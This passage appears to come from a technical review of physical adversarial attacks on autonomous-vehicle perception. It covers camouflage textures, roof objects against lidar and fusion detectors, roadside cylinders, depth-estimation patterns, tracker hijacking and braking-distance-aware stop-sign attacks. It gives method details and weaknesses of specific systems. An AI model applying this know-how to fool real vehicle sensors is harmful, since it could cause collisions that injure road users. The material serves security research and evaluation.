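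Results also vary between studies. The gradient calibration texture had an average AP of about 0.02 on YOLOv3 in the tests that introduced it but 0.12 here, although some researchers worked on both studies. R-PGA's own figures might also rise when another group tests it.

R-PGA had a much smaller effect on two stronger detectors, GLIP and DINO, which Lou and colleagues call vision foundation models. GLIP learned from pictures paired with text, while DINO is a newer detector in the DETR family. R-PGA lowered AP from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP and from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO. Both still detected the car with the R-PGA texture better than YOLOv3 detected the plain car in the same conditions. These results hardly support their claim that the texture effectively compromises "even the most advanced large-scale vision systems".

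Apart from photographs of a toy car, the tests were digital, and all of them measured only detector output.

### Computing one texture on several detectors

Better rendering alone does not make a texture work on detectors it wasn't optimized against. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore optimized one texture against several detectors at once in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (May 2026). They address which detectors to use and what to do when the detectors' gradients conflict.

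To compare two detectors, they calculate the cosine similarity of their gradients g_a and g_b for the same pictures:

S = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|)

A value near 1 means the same change of texture weakens both detectors, while a value near −1 means a change that weakens one strengthens the other. The selection starts with the least similar pair in a pool of detectors, then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any of those already chosen is lowest, until the set is large enough. The final set contained YOLOv3 and three detectors built on the networks ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

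Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made a poor pair for computing a texture because their designs and gradients are similar. Going from two to four varied detectors improved transfer, but a fifth added almost nothing. For an attacker who can use only one detector, similarity to the other detectors is instead an advantage. A texture computed on Swin-T transferred better to other designs than one computed on YOLOv3 because Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the other detectors.

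Very different detectors produce conflicting gradients, and simply adding these together tends to give a sum that points mostly along the longest one. Liu and colleagues divide the texture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and, in each square, make the gradients perpendicular and equally long. For example, two gradients that are already perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 1, both end up with a length of about 7. The program then gives more weight to detectors that still find the car.

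The loss has two main parts. One lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its class. The other weakens and evens out the networks' internal response to the car. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence falls below 50%. They took their pictures from 5 to 40 m away, at elevations of 0° to 50°. The table gives success rates in simulation for the full method and for versions that lack one part.

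| Version | Four detectors used in the search | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| No loss on the detectors' output | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| No loss on the internal response | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Whole texture treated as one square | 62.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% |

The texture worked slightly better on the unfamiliar detectors than on the four it was computed on, which is unusual. This suggests that the search did not overfit to those four, though they may just be harder to fool. Either way, the result weakens the argument that an attacker must know which detector a car uses. However, the unfamiliar detectors were published research models, and the texture succeeded least often in low views of the side of the car.

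Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on segmentation. A texture computed on Swin-T and a segmentation network, KNet, lowered the overlap between KNet's outline of the car and the true one from 84% to 38%. For two segmentation networks that the search had not used, the overlap fell from 85% to 27% (MaskFormer) and only from 84% to 63% (SAN). Adding segmentation made the attack on detection slightly weaker, with an AP of 0.47 for Swin-T, compared with 0.41 for a texture computed on two detectors.

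Another texture targeted both Swin-T and DPT, a network that estimates distance from a single picture. The error in the estimated distance to the car was about seven times as large as with a texture computed only on detectors. In a vehicle that relies on cameras alone, a distance estimate from the same picture might therefore fail together with the detector. But the search for the texture had full access to DPT, and the group did not test whether the error would make a vehicle brake later.

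### Textures meant to look natural

The patterns in these studies remain conspicuous, but some groups have tried to make adversarial textures look more natural. Dimitriu and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create vehicle patterns from a text prompt. Fang, Gong and colleagues instead train an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs (*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, 2026).

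Their program can take its style from the vehicle's immediate surroundings, which would require repainting the vehicle whenever it moved, or from something common in that type of scene, such as buildings in a city or trees along a road. The generator first learns to copy the style while keeping the vehicle's pattern of light and dark. A later round of training adds a loss that makes a detector classify the vehicle as background, together with a penalty for changing the colours learned earlier.

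On 400 test photographs from COCO, which include boats and aircraft as well as road vehicles, Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 fell from 0.86 to 0.15 with the first style and 0.17 with the second. Pictures made with access to Faster R-CNN also reduced YOLOv8's AP from 0.91 to 0.39, averaged over the two styles, although the training had not used YOLOv8.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. It produces an edited photograph, not a texture that someone could wrap round a car. The generator can optimise the pattern for each picture separately, whereas a painted car has one fixed pattern for all viewpoints. The low AP figures are therefore not comparable with those for R-PGA or RAUCA.

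The group also asked people which picture best matched the reference style, its own or those from two earlier methods. Participants chose the new method in 53% of cases when the style came from the immediate surroundings and in 85% when it came from the type of scene. This test measured how well the style matched, not whether the vehicle would arouse suspicion, and a van painted to match a hedge could still look very odd on a motorway.

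A car textured to resemble the trees behind it may also be harder for human drivers to see, whereas one covered in a garish mosaic remains easy to spot. Fang and colleagues measured detection, similarity to the original picture and people's preferences, and tested whether general-purpose AI models that accept images could detect the vehicle. They did not test how a driving system or a human driver would respond.

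## 2020–2026: textured objects against 3D detectors, lidar and sensor fusion

The textures described so far target networks that receive only camera images. In two studies, a texture alone often hid an object from a network that also received the object's normal lidar points. Paint doesn't change an object's shape and has little effect on the laser measurements, so a common argument is that a car with lidar would detect the object anyway. Whether it does depends on how the network combines the two sensors.

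### What lidar measures

A lidar unit sends out short laser pulses in known directions and times each reflection. Light travels about 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m there and back, and the surface is 30 m away. Each reflection gives one point in space. A full turn of the sensor, called a sweep, gives a cloud of points on the surfaces around the car.

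A lidar pulse's travel time doesn't depend on colour, so an adversarial texture in ordinary colours cannot move the points, and a van with one produces almost the same point cloud as a plain van. Paint does affect the strength of each reflection, which many lidar units also record, and a very dark or mirror-like surface may return too little light to register.

A lidar point cloud is much sparser than a photograph. Suppose a lidar has 32 beams spread over 41° from top to bottom and takes a reading every third of a degree as it turns. On a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, 10 m away, it takes about 31 readings across in each of six rows, or nearly 190 points. At 40 m it takes about eight readings across in one or two rows, while the camera in the earlier example still records 45 pixels across the car. Training on both sensors may therefore lead a network to rely heavily on the image for distant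 or small objects.

Detectors that use lidar usually output 3D boxes, each with a position and size in metres and a heading. Many are bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, which combine the sensor data into a map seen from above and place the boxes in it.

### Hiding a car from lidar with roof cargo

Lidar detectors are neural networks too, and an unusual shape can mislead them. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues, mostly from Uber's self-driving unit, searched for an object that would hide a car from the detector when placed on its roof. They chose the roof because other traffic rarely blocks it from view and people already carry furniture and canoes there.

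They used KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with camera and lidar data. The search began with a sphere made of 320 triangles. For each recorded car, the program estimated where the roof was, put the object on it, calculated where the laser beams would hit the object and added these points to the cloud. It then adjusted the triangles' corners to minimise

Σ −IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

The sum covers the boxes y that the detector proposes for the car, s is the score of each box, and y* is the true box. A box with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the sum. If a new shape lowers the score to 0.3, the same box adds 0.29. Some detectors convert the cloud into a grid of filled and empty cells, which blocks the gradient. For these detectors, the group used an evolutionary search over 16 candidate shapes at a time.

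Tu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector found the car with an IoU above 0.7 without the object on its roof, but not with it. The success rate was 77% against the detector PIXOR, 81% against a variant of PIXOR, 58% against PointPillar and 32% against PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point on the car, which makes a nearby car with many points almost impossible to hide. An object computed on PointPillar transferred to PIXOR in 55% of cases, but one computed on PIXOR transferred to PointPillar in only 8%.

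Some of these successes are less serious than they sound because the IoU limit is strict. A correctly sized box shifted 35 cm sideways from a 1.8 m wide car has an IoU below 0.7, so some of the "hidden" cars may have been detected with a slightly misplaced box.

Ordinary cargo also caused failures. Against PIXOR, an unaltered couch and an unaltered canoe on the roof had success rates of 23% and 27%. After the search moved points on their surfaces by up to 3 cm, the rates rose to 69% and 60%. Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs cut the original attack's success rate from 77% to 14%, even though the group computed a new object against the retrained network.

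Colour played no part in these results, because Tu and colleagues used versions of the detectors that ignore the strength of reflections. Their study shows that lidar does not guarantee detection, although the attacker had to add a solid object to the car.

### When a texture outweighs the lidar points

The claim that lidar defeats a texture assumes that either the camera or the lidar can report the object on its own, but many networks combine the data in other ways. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attacked two networks, one from each of two common designs.

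In a cascaded design, such as Frustum-PointNet, an image detector first draws a 2D box around the car. The network then processes only the lidar points in the wedge of space behind that box. If a texture prevents the detector from drawing the box, the network never processes the lidar points on the car, however clear they are. In a fusion design, such as EPNet, the network processes the image and the lidar point cloud in parallel and attaches image features to the points before it proposes any boxes. A misleading image can then lower a box's score even though the lidar points are correct.

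Abdelfattah and colleagues also put their object on the car's roof. They started from a sphere with a 40 cm radius and optimised its shape, its colours or both on 3,712 KITTI scenes. The texture was coarse, with one colour at each of 162 vertices, blended smoothly between them. They did not alter the car's paint. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each network missed, again with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

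| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (fusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Optimised for lidar only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised for the camera only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Optimised for both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The EPNet column shows the separate effects of texture and shape. The camera-only attack changed only the sphere's colours and raised the rate from 5.5% to 48.6%. An optimised shape had almost no effect in plain grey, but it added another 15 percentage points when combined with an adversarial texture.

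The Frustum-PointNet column is harder to interpret. In the camera-only test, the object appeared in the image but not in the lidar data, which could not happen on a road. The lidar-only test used the true image boxes, so the image detector could not fail. The plain sphere also caused many errors by itself. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest this is because the network's training included hardly any objects on top of cars.

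EPNet resembles PointRCNN with image features added, so its results can be roughly compared with those of the lidar-only attack by Tu and colleagues, although the two groups used different objects. Shape alone hid 32% of cars from PointRCNN but 6% from EPNet, while shape and texture together hid 63% from EPNet. These results suggest that adding a camera can protect a network against adversarial shapes while making it vulnerable to adversarial textures.

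The study ran all of these tests on edited recordings and gave the attackers full access to the networks. It tested a textured object on a car rather than a fully textured car, which would show the camera far more adversarial surface but keep its normal outline in the lidar data.

Two other attacks from 2021 also used shape to affect both sensors. In a follow-up described by Abdelfattah and colleagues, Tu's group used a single 3D object to attack MMF, a fusion detector that is not publicly available. MSF-ADV, by Cao and colleagues, deforms a mesh so that cameras and lidar both miss it, according to *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026). *AdvMTO* also reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that patches aimed only at the camera can compromise camera–lidar networks.

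### Camera-only detectors and the objects nearby

Lidar can help only in cars that have it. Abdelfattah and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most autonomous vehicles relied on both lidar and cameras. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes strong interest in camera-only systems, which many car makers prefer because lidar hardware is expensive. Neither paper includes a count of vehicles on the road.

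Camera-only BEV detectors build their map from several cameras around the car and infer every distance from the images. The main public test for them is nuScenes, a set of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Studies report mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over several object classes. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, measured along the ground.

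Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, computed a car texture meant to hide both the car and the objects around it. They represented the car as a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, so that a program can draw the car from any side. The search changed the car's colours but not its shape. It placed the car at random positions and headings in front of the camera and lowered the detector's confidence in every box in the picture.

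The study used an ordinary car as a control. BEVDet's mAP was 0.307 on the original pictures, 0.234 with the ordinary car pasted in and 0.132 with the textured one. The ordinary car accounts for about 40% of the total drop, because it covered other objects and because any box on it was scored as a false detection, since it was not in the list of true objects. The texture accounts for the rest. Texturing only the front, side or rear of the car still lowered mAP to about 0.15.

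The textures also transferred well between detectors. One computed on BEVFormer, another BEV detector, lowered BEVDet's mAP to 0.140, almost as much as one computed on BEVDet itself. But the program pasted the car over the recorded image without checking whether a nearer object should have hidden it. *SABER* criticises this and notes that the test added two cars to each view, which blocked much of the scene.

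*SABER* uses a free-standing cylinder, 2 m high and 60 cm across, instead of a car. The program places it beside a parked or moving vehicle, usually 10 cm from the right rear corner. It draws the cylinder in every camera view where it would appear and removes any part hidden by a nearer object. For detectors that use several frames, it keeps the cylinder in the same place in the scene across frames. The program searches for a texture that lowers the confidence of boxes on nearby vehicles, shifts those boxes and makes the detector's internal map differ as much as possible from the map without the cylinder.

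The table gives mAP on the 6,019 test samples, with grey cylinders in the same positions as a control.

| Detector | No cylinders | Grey cylinders | Adversarial cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

Colour accounted for nearly all of the drop in mAP. In a version of the BEVDet test without the correction for hidden parts, mAP was 0.263 with grey cylinders, 0.252 when the search changed only their shape, 0.136 when it changed only their colours and 0.130 when it changed both.

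An attacker can hide a vehicle by placing an object next to it, without touching the vehicle as painting would require. The same cylinder works beside many vehicles, whereas the painted car in Hu and colleagues' black-box attack had almost no effect on the detection of its neighbours.

The set-up favoured the attacker, however, by using up to 15 cylinders at once. When the researchers put a single cylinder at a random visible spot 7 to 27 m from the camera car, mAP fell only from 0.300 with a grey cylinder to 0.243 with an adversarial one. With ten cylinders, it fell from 0.215 to 0.034. One painted bollard at the roadside would probably have an effect closer to the single-cylinder result.

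The researchers conclude that the detectors depend too much on context, meaning which objects usually appear near each other. Some of the cylinders developed patterns that resemble pedestrians, which is consistent with this. But strong colours beside a vehicle could also disturb the image features that the detector uses to find the vehicle, and the tests do not distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also printed a cylinder and photographed it beside real vehicles. In the examples they show, bounding boxes on nearby vehicles moved or vanished and false ones appeared, but they report no success rate.

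### How past frames preserve evidence

Many 3D detectors use recent frames as well as the current one, which gives an attacker more evidence to suppress. BEVFusion, a camera–lidar network, merges the current lidar sweep with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction, a similar network, uses ten earlier sweeps. The software shifts each earlier sweep to correct for the car's movement, so points on a stationary object line up.

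If a traffic cone reflects 30 laser beams in each sweep, BEVFusion receives 300 points on it from ten sweeps. The points differ between sweeps because the beams hit slightly different parts of the cone as the car moves. An attack that alters only the latest sweep leaves the other 270 points unchanged.

BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, stores its past as a map that it updates with each set of pictures:

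h_j = Φ(h_j−1, X_j, ξ_j)

Here h_j is the map after frame j, X_j is the set of pictures from that frame, and ξ_j describes the time and the car's movement. The current prediction depends on the previous map, which depends on all the earlier pictures. A cone that was clearly visible a few frames ago can therefore still raise the score.

Cui and colleagues built *AdvMTO* to attack this accumulated evidence. They represented a traffic cone as small flat discs, a form of Gaussian splatting in which each disc also gives the direction of the surface. The program uses these discs to draw the cone in the camera image and to calculate the lidar points on it separately for every past sweep. For BEVFormer, it also passes the gradient back through each update of the map, so the colours must also work in earlier images.

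They measured how much earlier pictures contribute by changing them while keeping the current picture the same. BEVFormer's average score for the plain cone was 0.79. The average fell to 0.24 when the adversarial cone replaced the plain cone in only the current picture, and to 0.10 when it did so in all of them. Earlier pictures of a plain cone preserved some evidence, but most of the drop came from the current picture.

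On a real road, the paint on a cone appears in every frame, so an earlier frame helps the detector only if the texture worked less well from that position. The frame histories in these tests included views from the car's approach, and the attack still succeeded in 155 of 181 cases. Passing the gradient through the earlier frames made little difference, as the attack succeeded in 152 cases without that step.

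In the lidar tests, BEVFusion gave the plain cone an average score of 0.33 when its points appeared only in the current sweep and 0.44 when they appeared in all ten. A simulation that leaves an object out of the earlier sweeps therefore makes the object harder to detect even without an attack.

### Texture alone and texture with shape

The full *AdvMTO* dataset has 919 cone placements in 436 nuScenes scenes, divided into sets for the search, for choosing between versions and for the final test. Cui and colleagues began with 450 test placements and kept only those where all three detectors found the plain cone. The results come from the remaining 181 placements, in 86 scenes. In each, the cone stood 6.5 m ahead of the camera car, at or near the centre of its path.

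A detector finds the cone if it reports a traffic cone within 1 m of the true position with a score of at least 0.3. An attack succeeds if it pushes that score below 0.3. The table gives the success rates, including those for a version of MSF-ADV that Cui and colleagues built themselves for comparison. The rates cover only placements where the detector found both groups' plain cones, 142 to 179 per detector.

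| Change to the cone | DeepInteraction (camera and lidar) | BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | 100% | 22.9% | 85.5% |
| Shape only | 33.8% | 60.2% | not tested |
| Texture and shape | 100% | 80.7% | not tested |
| MSF-ADV, shape only | 72.5% | 3.0% | 41.9% |

In the texture-only tests, the lidar points were identical to those of a plain cone. DeepInteraction missed the cone every time, and its average score fell from 0.54 to 0.03. BEVFusion still detected it in most cases, and its average score fell only from 0.44 to 0.37. Both networks combine a camera with lidar, so a texture's success does not depend only on whether there is a second sensor. The weight the network gives each sensor seems to matter more.

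Changing the cone's shape reversed the pattern. Cui and colleagues moved parts of its surface by at most 10 cm, and this alone hid it from BEVFusion in 60% of cases. BEVFusion missed the cone in 116 of 180 placements when given the altered lidar data with a picture of the plain cone, and in 44 when given the altered picture with the plain lidar data. An attacker would therefore hide a cone from BEVFusion more effectively by changing its shape than by painting it, and most effectively by doing both.

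Random colours had no such effect, unlike the random mosaics in most of the vehicle studies. The group made cones with random patterns that looked about as different from the original as the adversarial ones did. All three detectors scored these cones slightly higher on average than the plain one.

The comparison with MSF-ADV favours the newer method. Cao and colleagues designed MSF-ADV to fit one scene at a time, but Cui and colleagues made it produce a single shape for all scenes and gave it a fixed texture. Its 3% success rate against BEVFusion is therefore weak evidence of how well the original attack works.

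A cone is also easy to hide from lidar. The simulated cone returned at most 34 points per sweep, whereas a car at the same distance would return several hundred. The 100% result for DeepInteraction is strong evidence that a texture can outweigh correct lidar points, but the result may not hold for a van. The simulation also used the same range of lidar reflection strengths whatever the cone's colours, and its camera images ignored objects in front of the cone. The attackers had full access to each network, and every test was digital.

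At 6.5 m, the cone is well inside the braking distance at 30 mph. Cui and colleagues also tested textures computed for several headings, and BEVFormer's average score for the cone with such a texture rose from 0.07 at 6.5 m to 0.60 at 10 m. A car using BEVFormer might therefore detect the cone from farther away and lose it close up. The car's response would then depend on its tracker and planner, which the study does not include.

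### Textures that change the estimated distance

A car without lidar has to estimate distance from its camera images, and a texture can distort this estimate even when the car classifies the object correctly. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that estimate the distance at every pixel of a single image. They report that Tesla has explored using such networks in its production driver-assistance system.

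The 3D²Fool method repeats a small pattern over the whole vehicle and minimises the average of (1/d)² over the vehicle's pixels, where d is the distance the network estimates. This value is 0.01 at 10 m and 0.0001 at 100 m, so minimising it favours patterns that make the vehicle appear farther away. The method adds simulated rain, fog, glare and shadow to make the pattern work in bad weather. With printed textures on model vehicles, the error in estimated distance exceeded 10 m.

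Earlier attacks on distance estimation used flat patches, which mostly changed the estimate only around the patch. A texture covering the whole vehicle can change the estimate for every part of it, leaving the planner with no correct estimate of the vehicle's distance.

Stereo cameras are harder to fool in this way because they calculate distance from geometry. Two cameras side by side record an object at slightly different positions, and the size of the shift gives the distance:

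distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 cm between the cameras, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels between the left and right pictures. The software finds this shift by matching each part of one picture with the same part of the other. Stripes make the matching ambiguous. If they repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and find a shift of 40 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 m, or 20 pixels, which puts it at 15 m.

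The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found that several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks were vulnerable to simple visual patterns. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

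An ordinary striped fence can have the same effect as a pattern computed to fool a network. The error can go in either direction. In the projection test, the danger was an unnecessary stop, which could cause a collision with the traffic behind, whereas 3D²Fool makes a vehicle appear further away than it is. Lidar measures distance directly, so it could correct both errors if the car has it and its software gives the measurement enough weight.

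## 2020–2026: from missed detections to driving errors

An adversarial texture can cause an accident only if the detector's error changes how the car drives. Trackers prevent many errors from doing so. In the most thorough test, a simulated car never ran a stop sign altered by published attacks, even though the strongest attack had a 71% success rate against the detector. When the researchers accounted for the car's braking distance in computing the patterns, the car ran the sign in about 70% of trials. There is much less evidence on how driving systems respond to vehicles with adversarial textures.

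### How a tracker starts, keeps and drops an object

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard tracker design. The tracker predicts each object's next box from its estimated position and velocity, then pairs the prediction with one of the detector's new boxes, usually by how much they overlap. If no new box matches, the tracker keeps using its prediction.

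Two settings, H and R, control how quickly the tracker responds. It reports a new object only after H consecutive detections, which filters out brief false alarms, and drops an object after R consecutive frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second, but note that real systems usually use smaller values. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware, another open-source driving system.

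Suppose a texture hides a parked van for five frames after the tracker has started to follow it. With R = 60 or R = 6, the planner still receives a predicted position in every frame. With R = 5, the tracker drops the van and needs H new detections before reporting it again.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in over 98% of frames, which no published attack had achieved. The figure is 59/60, because one detection in every 60 frames can be enough to keep the object tracked. An attack with this success rate would not necessarily work most of the time. If the detector had a 98.3% chance of missing the object in each frame, independently of the others, it would miss all 60 frames of a given two-second stretch only 36% of the time. A 50% chance of missing all 60 would require a miss rate of 98.9% per frame. With Apollo's R of 6, however, a 50% chance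 of six misses in a row requires only 89%.

The 98% figure also applies only to an object that the tracker already follows. A parked van's texture is visible as soon as the van comes into view, so the attacker may be able to keep the tracker from starting. If a detector misses the van in 60% of frames at random, the chance of six detections in a row within 60 frames is only about 13%. With H = 3, the chance of three in a row is about 93%. A texture with a success rate far below 98% could therefore delay tracking under the recommended settings, but probably not under Autoware's.

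### Moving a track instead of breaking it

Jia and colleagues proposed tracker hijacking, an attack that needs only a few frames. In those frames, the pattern erases the car's true box and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker pairs this false box with the car and calculates a sideways velocity. When the attack stops, the true box may be too far from the predicted one to match. If it is, the tracker keeps the drifting track for up to R frames and treats the real car as a new object. It does not report this new object until after H detections.

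The false box must be as far from the true one as possible while still matching the track. For example, if the tracker accepts an IoU of 0.3 or more, a box 1.8 m wide can shift sideways by up to 97 cm. A shift of that size in a thirtieth of a second is a speed of 29 m/s. If a Kalman filter added only a tenth of this speed to its estimate, the track would still move sideways at nearly 3 m/s and cross most of a lane in a second.

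The group tested the attack on 20 clips from a public set of driving videos, with YOLOv3 as the detector. In ten clips the attack aimed to make a parked car appear to pull into the lane, and in the other ten to make the car ahead appear to leave it. The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three, while erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. Success meant that the car's detected box no longer matched any existing track, so these rates do not measure crashes.

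The two aims also differ in danger. With the recommended settings, a false car can stay in the lane for two seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 27 m in that time, so the planner may well brake hard. When the real car ahead disappears, the tracker recovers it 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, and the following car travels less than 3 m in those 0.2 seconds. A needless stop therefore seems more likely than a collision with the car ahead.

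All these tests were digital, and the program computed a new pattern for each frame, whereas a printed patch cannot change between frames. In *ControlLoc* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with Apollo's tracker and found success rates of only 24.8% on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. Often the true box disappeared but no usable false box replaced it, or the detector output several boxes. Qi Alfred Chen worked on both studies and on Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests, so much of the evidence on both sides of this question comes from overlapping teams.

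*ControlLoc* improves the attack by first searching for the best place on the car for the patch, then alternating between creating the false box and adjusting its position. The researchers printed patches 74 cm square and fixed them to the back of a real car. With Apollo's detector and tracker, the attack succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos, and the same error never occurred when the car had no patch.

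Ma and colleagues then tested the effect on Apollo in a driving simulator, at 20 and 40 km/h. With the attack, 81.3% of runs ended in a collision or needless emergency stop, while none did without it. But the researchers fed the hijacked track directly into Apollo instead of rendering the patch for a simulated camera. Needless stops occurred in 91% of the relevant runs, although the printed patch had succeeded in only 80% of the matching videos, so the runs probably started from successful hijackings. The simulation therefore shows how a hijacked track can affect the planner, but does not measure how often a patch would cause an accident.

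### Stop-sign attacks against a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested attacks that only hide the object. They chose the strongest published stop-sign attacks against the detectors YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt two attacks and printed signs for the third from images its developers had shared. Their version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers succeeded 61.0% of the time within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%.

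The researchers put full-size prints at the roadside and filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away, along the line a car would take. In earlier studies, the camera had mostly moved straight towards the sign. The detection rate for each distance band is based on at least 400 frames.

A simulated drive then used these detection rates. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as a detection, which the program either passed to the tracker or randomly dropped, based on the miss rate measured at that distance. For example, if a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames within a distance range, the program dropped each detection in that range with 60% probability. The tracker, planner and controller then determined how the car moved, which set its distance from the sign in the next frame. The test was therefore closed-loop, although the simulated car never processed an image of the altered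 sign.

The table gives the average success rate over the nine distance bands, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. SIB and FTE are attacks from 2019 and 2022, respectively. The group made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Attack | Detector | Success against the detector | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
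| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks worked mainly at long range, where missing the sign matters little. As the car came closer, the detector found the sign often enough for the tracker to start following it before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The zeros are not conclusive, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% at a 95% confidence level. The published tables are also inconsistent about the plain sign. One lists no violations at any of the three speeds. Another covers only the speeds at which the car always stopped for a plain sign, which excludes 30 and 35 mph for YOLOv2 and 35 mph for YOLOv3. YOLOv2 did not detect even a plain sign beyond 20 m, about the braking distance at 35 mph, so the omissions are plausible and the driving system was unsafe at the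 omitted speeds even without an attack.

### Four frames before the braking point

The SIB attack on YOLOv3 shows why scattered misses have so little effect on a tracker. At 30 mph the braking distance is about 15 m, so the last useful frames are those taken between 20 m and 15 m from the sign. YOLOv3 detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames in this range.

A car at 30 mph crosses the 5 m band in 0.37 seconds, so a detector that processes 10 frames a second gets about four frames there. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 9.6% per frame, the chance of missing all four is 0.096⁴, or about one approach in 12,000. For an even chance of missing all four, the miss rate per frame would have to be 84%.

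On a real road, however, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames because neighbouring frames look alike. The table shows how much this matters when the overall miss rate is fixed at 9.6%.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all four frames |
|---|---|
| 9.6% (independent) | 0.008% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.6% |

With strong correlation, the chance rises from one approach in 12,000 to one in 20 or one in 10. Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random, which corresponds to the first row, so their simulation probably underestimated the danger. Replaying the real order of hits and misses from their videos would have avoided the problem.

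Correlation between misses probably would not have made this attack succeed often. Even in the worst case, YOLOv3 misses the sign in all four frames on fewer than one approach in ten. The tracker may also have started earlier, because YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 38% of frames between 25 m and 20 m. Correlation matters more when the miss rate is higher. At a miss rate of 50%, the chance of missing the sign in all four frames is 6% if misses are independent and 36% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

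### Two design faults and SysAdv

Wang and colleagues blame the failures on how earlier attacks chose the sizes of the sign during the search. These attacks used EOT with sizes spread evenly over a range, so a sign 300 pixels wide was as common as one 30 pixels wide. An approaching car records far more pictures of a small sign. The sign's width in pixels is

s = f · L / D

where f is the focal length in pixels, L is the sign's real width and D is its distance. If the car travels at a constant speed v and its camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames F for each additional pixel of width is

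dF/ds = η · f · L / (v · s²)

Halving a sign's size in the image quadruples the number of frames for each pixel of growth. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image of a sign 75 cm wide grows from 30 to 31 pixels while the car travels 81 cm, but from 60 to 61 pixels in 20 cm.

Earlier attacks were also designed without considering which distances affect whether the car stops. Within the braking distance, the car cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign, and at very long range the detector would miss even an unaltered sign. Training a pattern for these distances can weaken it at the distances where hiding the sign would change what the car does. In a separate simulation, the group computed Eykholt and colleagues' attack for signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide. It succeeded in 99% of frames at 4 to 5 m but in none at 10 to 15 m. When the range was narrowed to 30 to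 100 pixels, the success rate rose to 68% at 10 to 15 m and fell to 7% at 4 to 5 m.

The group's redesign, SysAdv, can be added to existing attacks. It draws each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s², using only sizes that correspond to distances between the braking point and the furthest point at which the detector finds a plain sign. The group printed the new signs and filmed them as before. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

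| Detector and attack | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2, with SysAdv | 66% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 0% | 0% | 13% | 57% | 99% |
| YOLOv3, with SysAdv | 0% | 35% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 52% |
| YOLOv5, with SysAdv | 0% | 4% | 47% | 93% | 100% |

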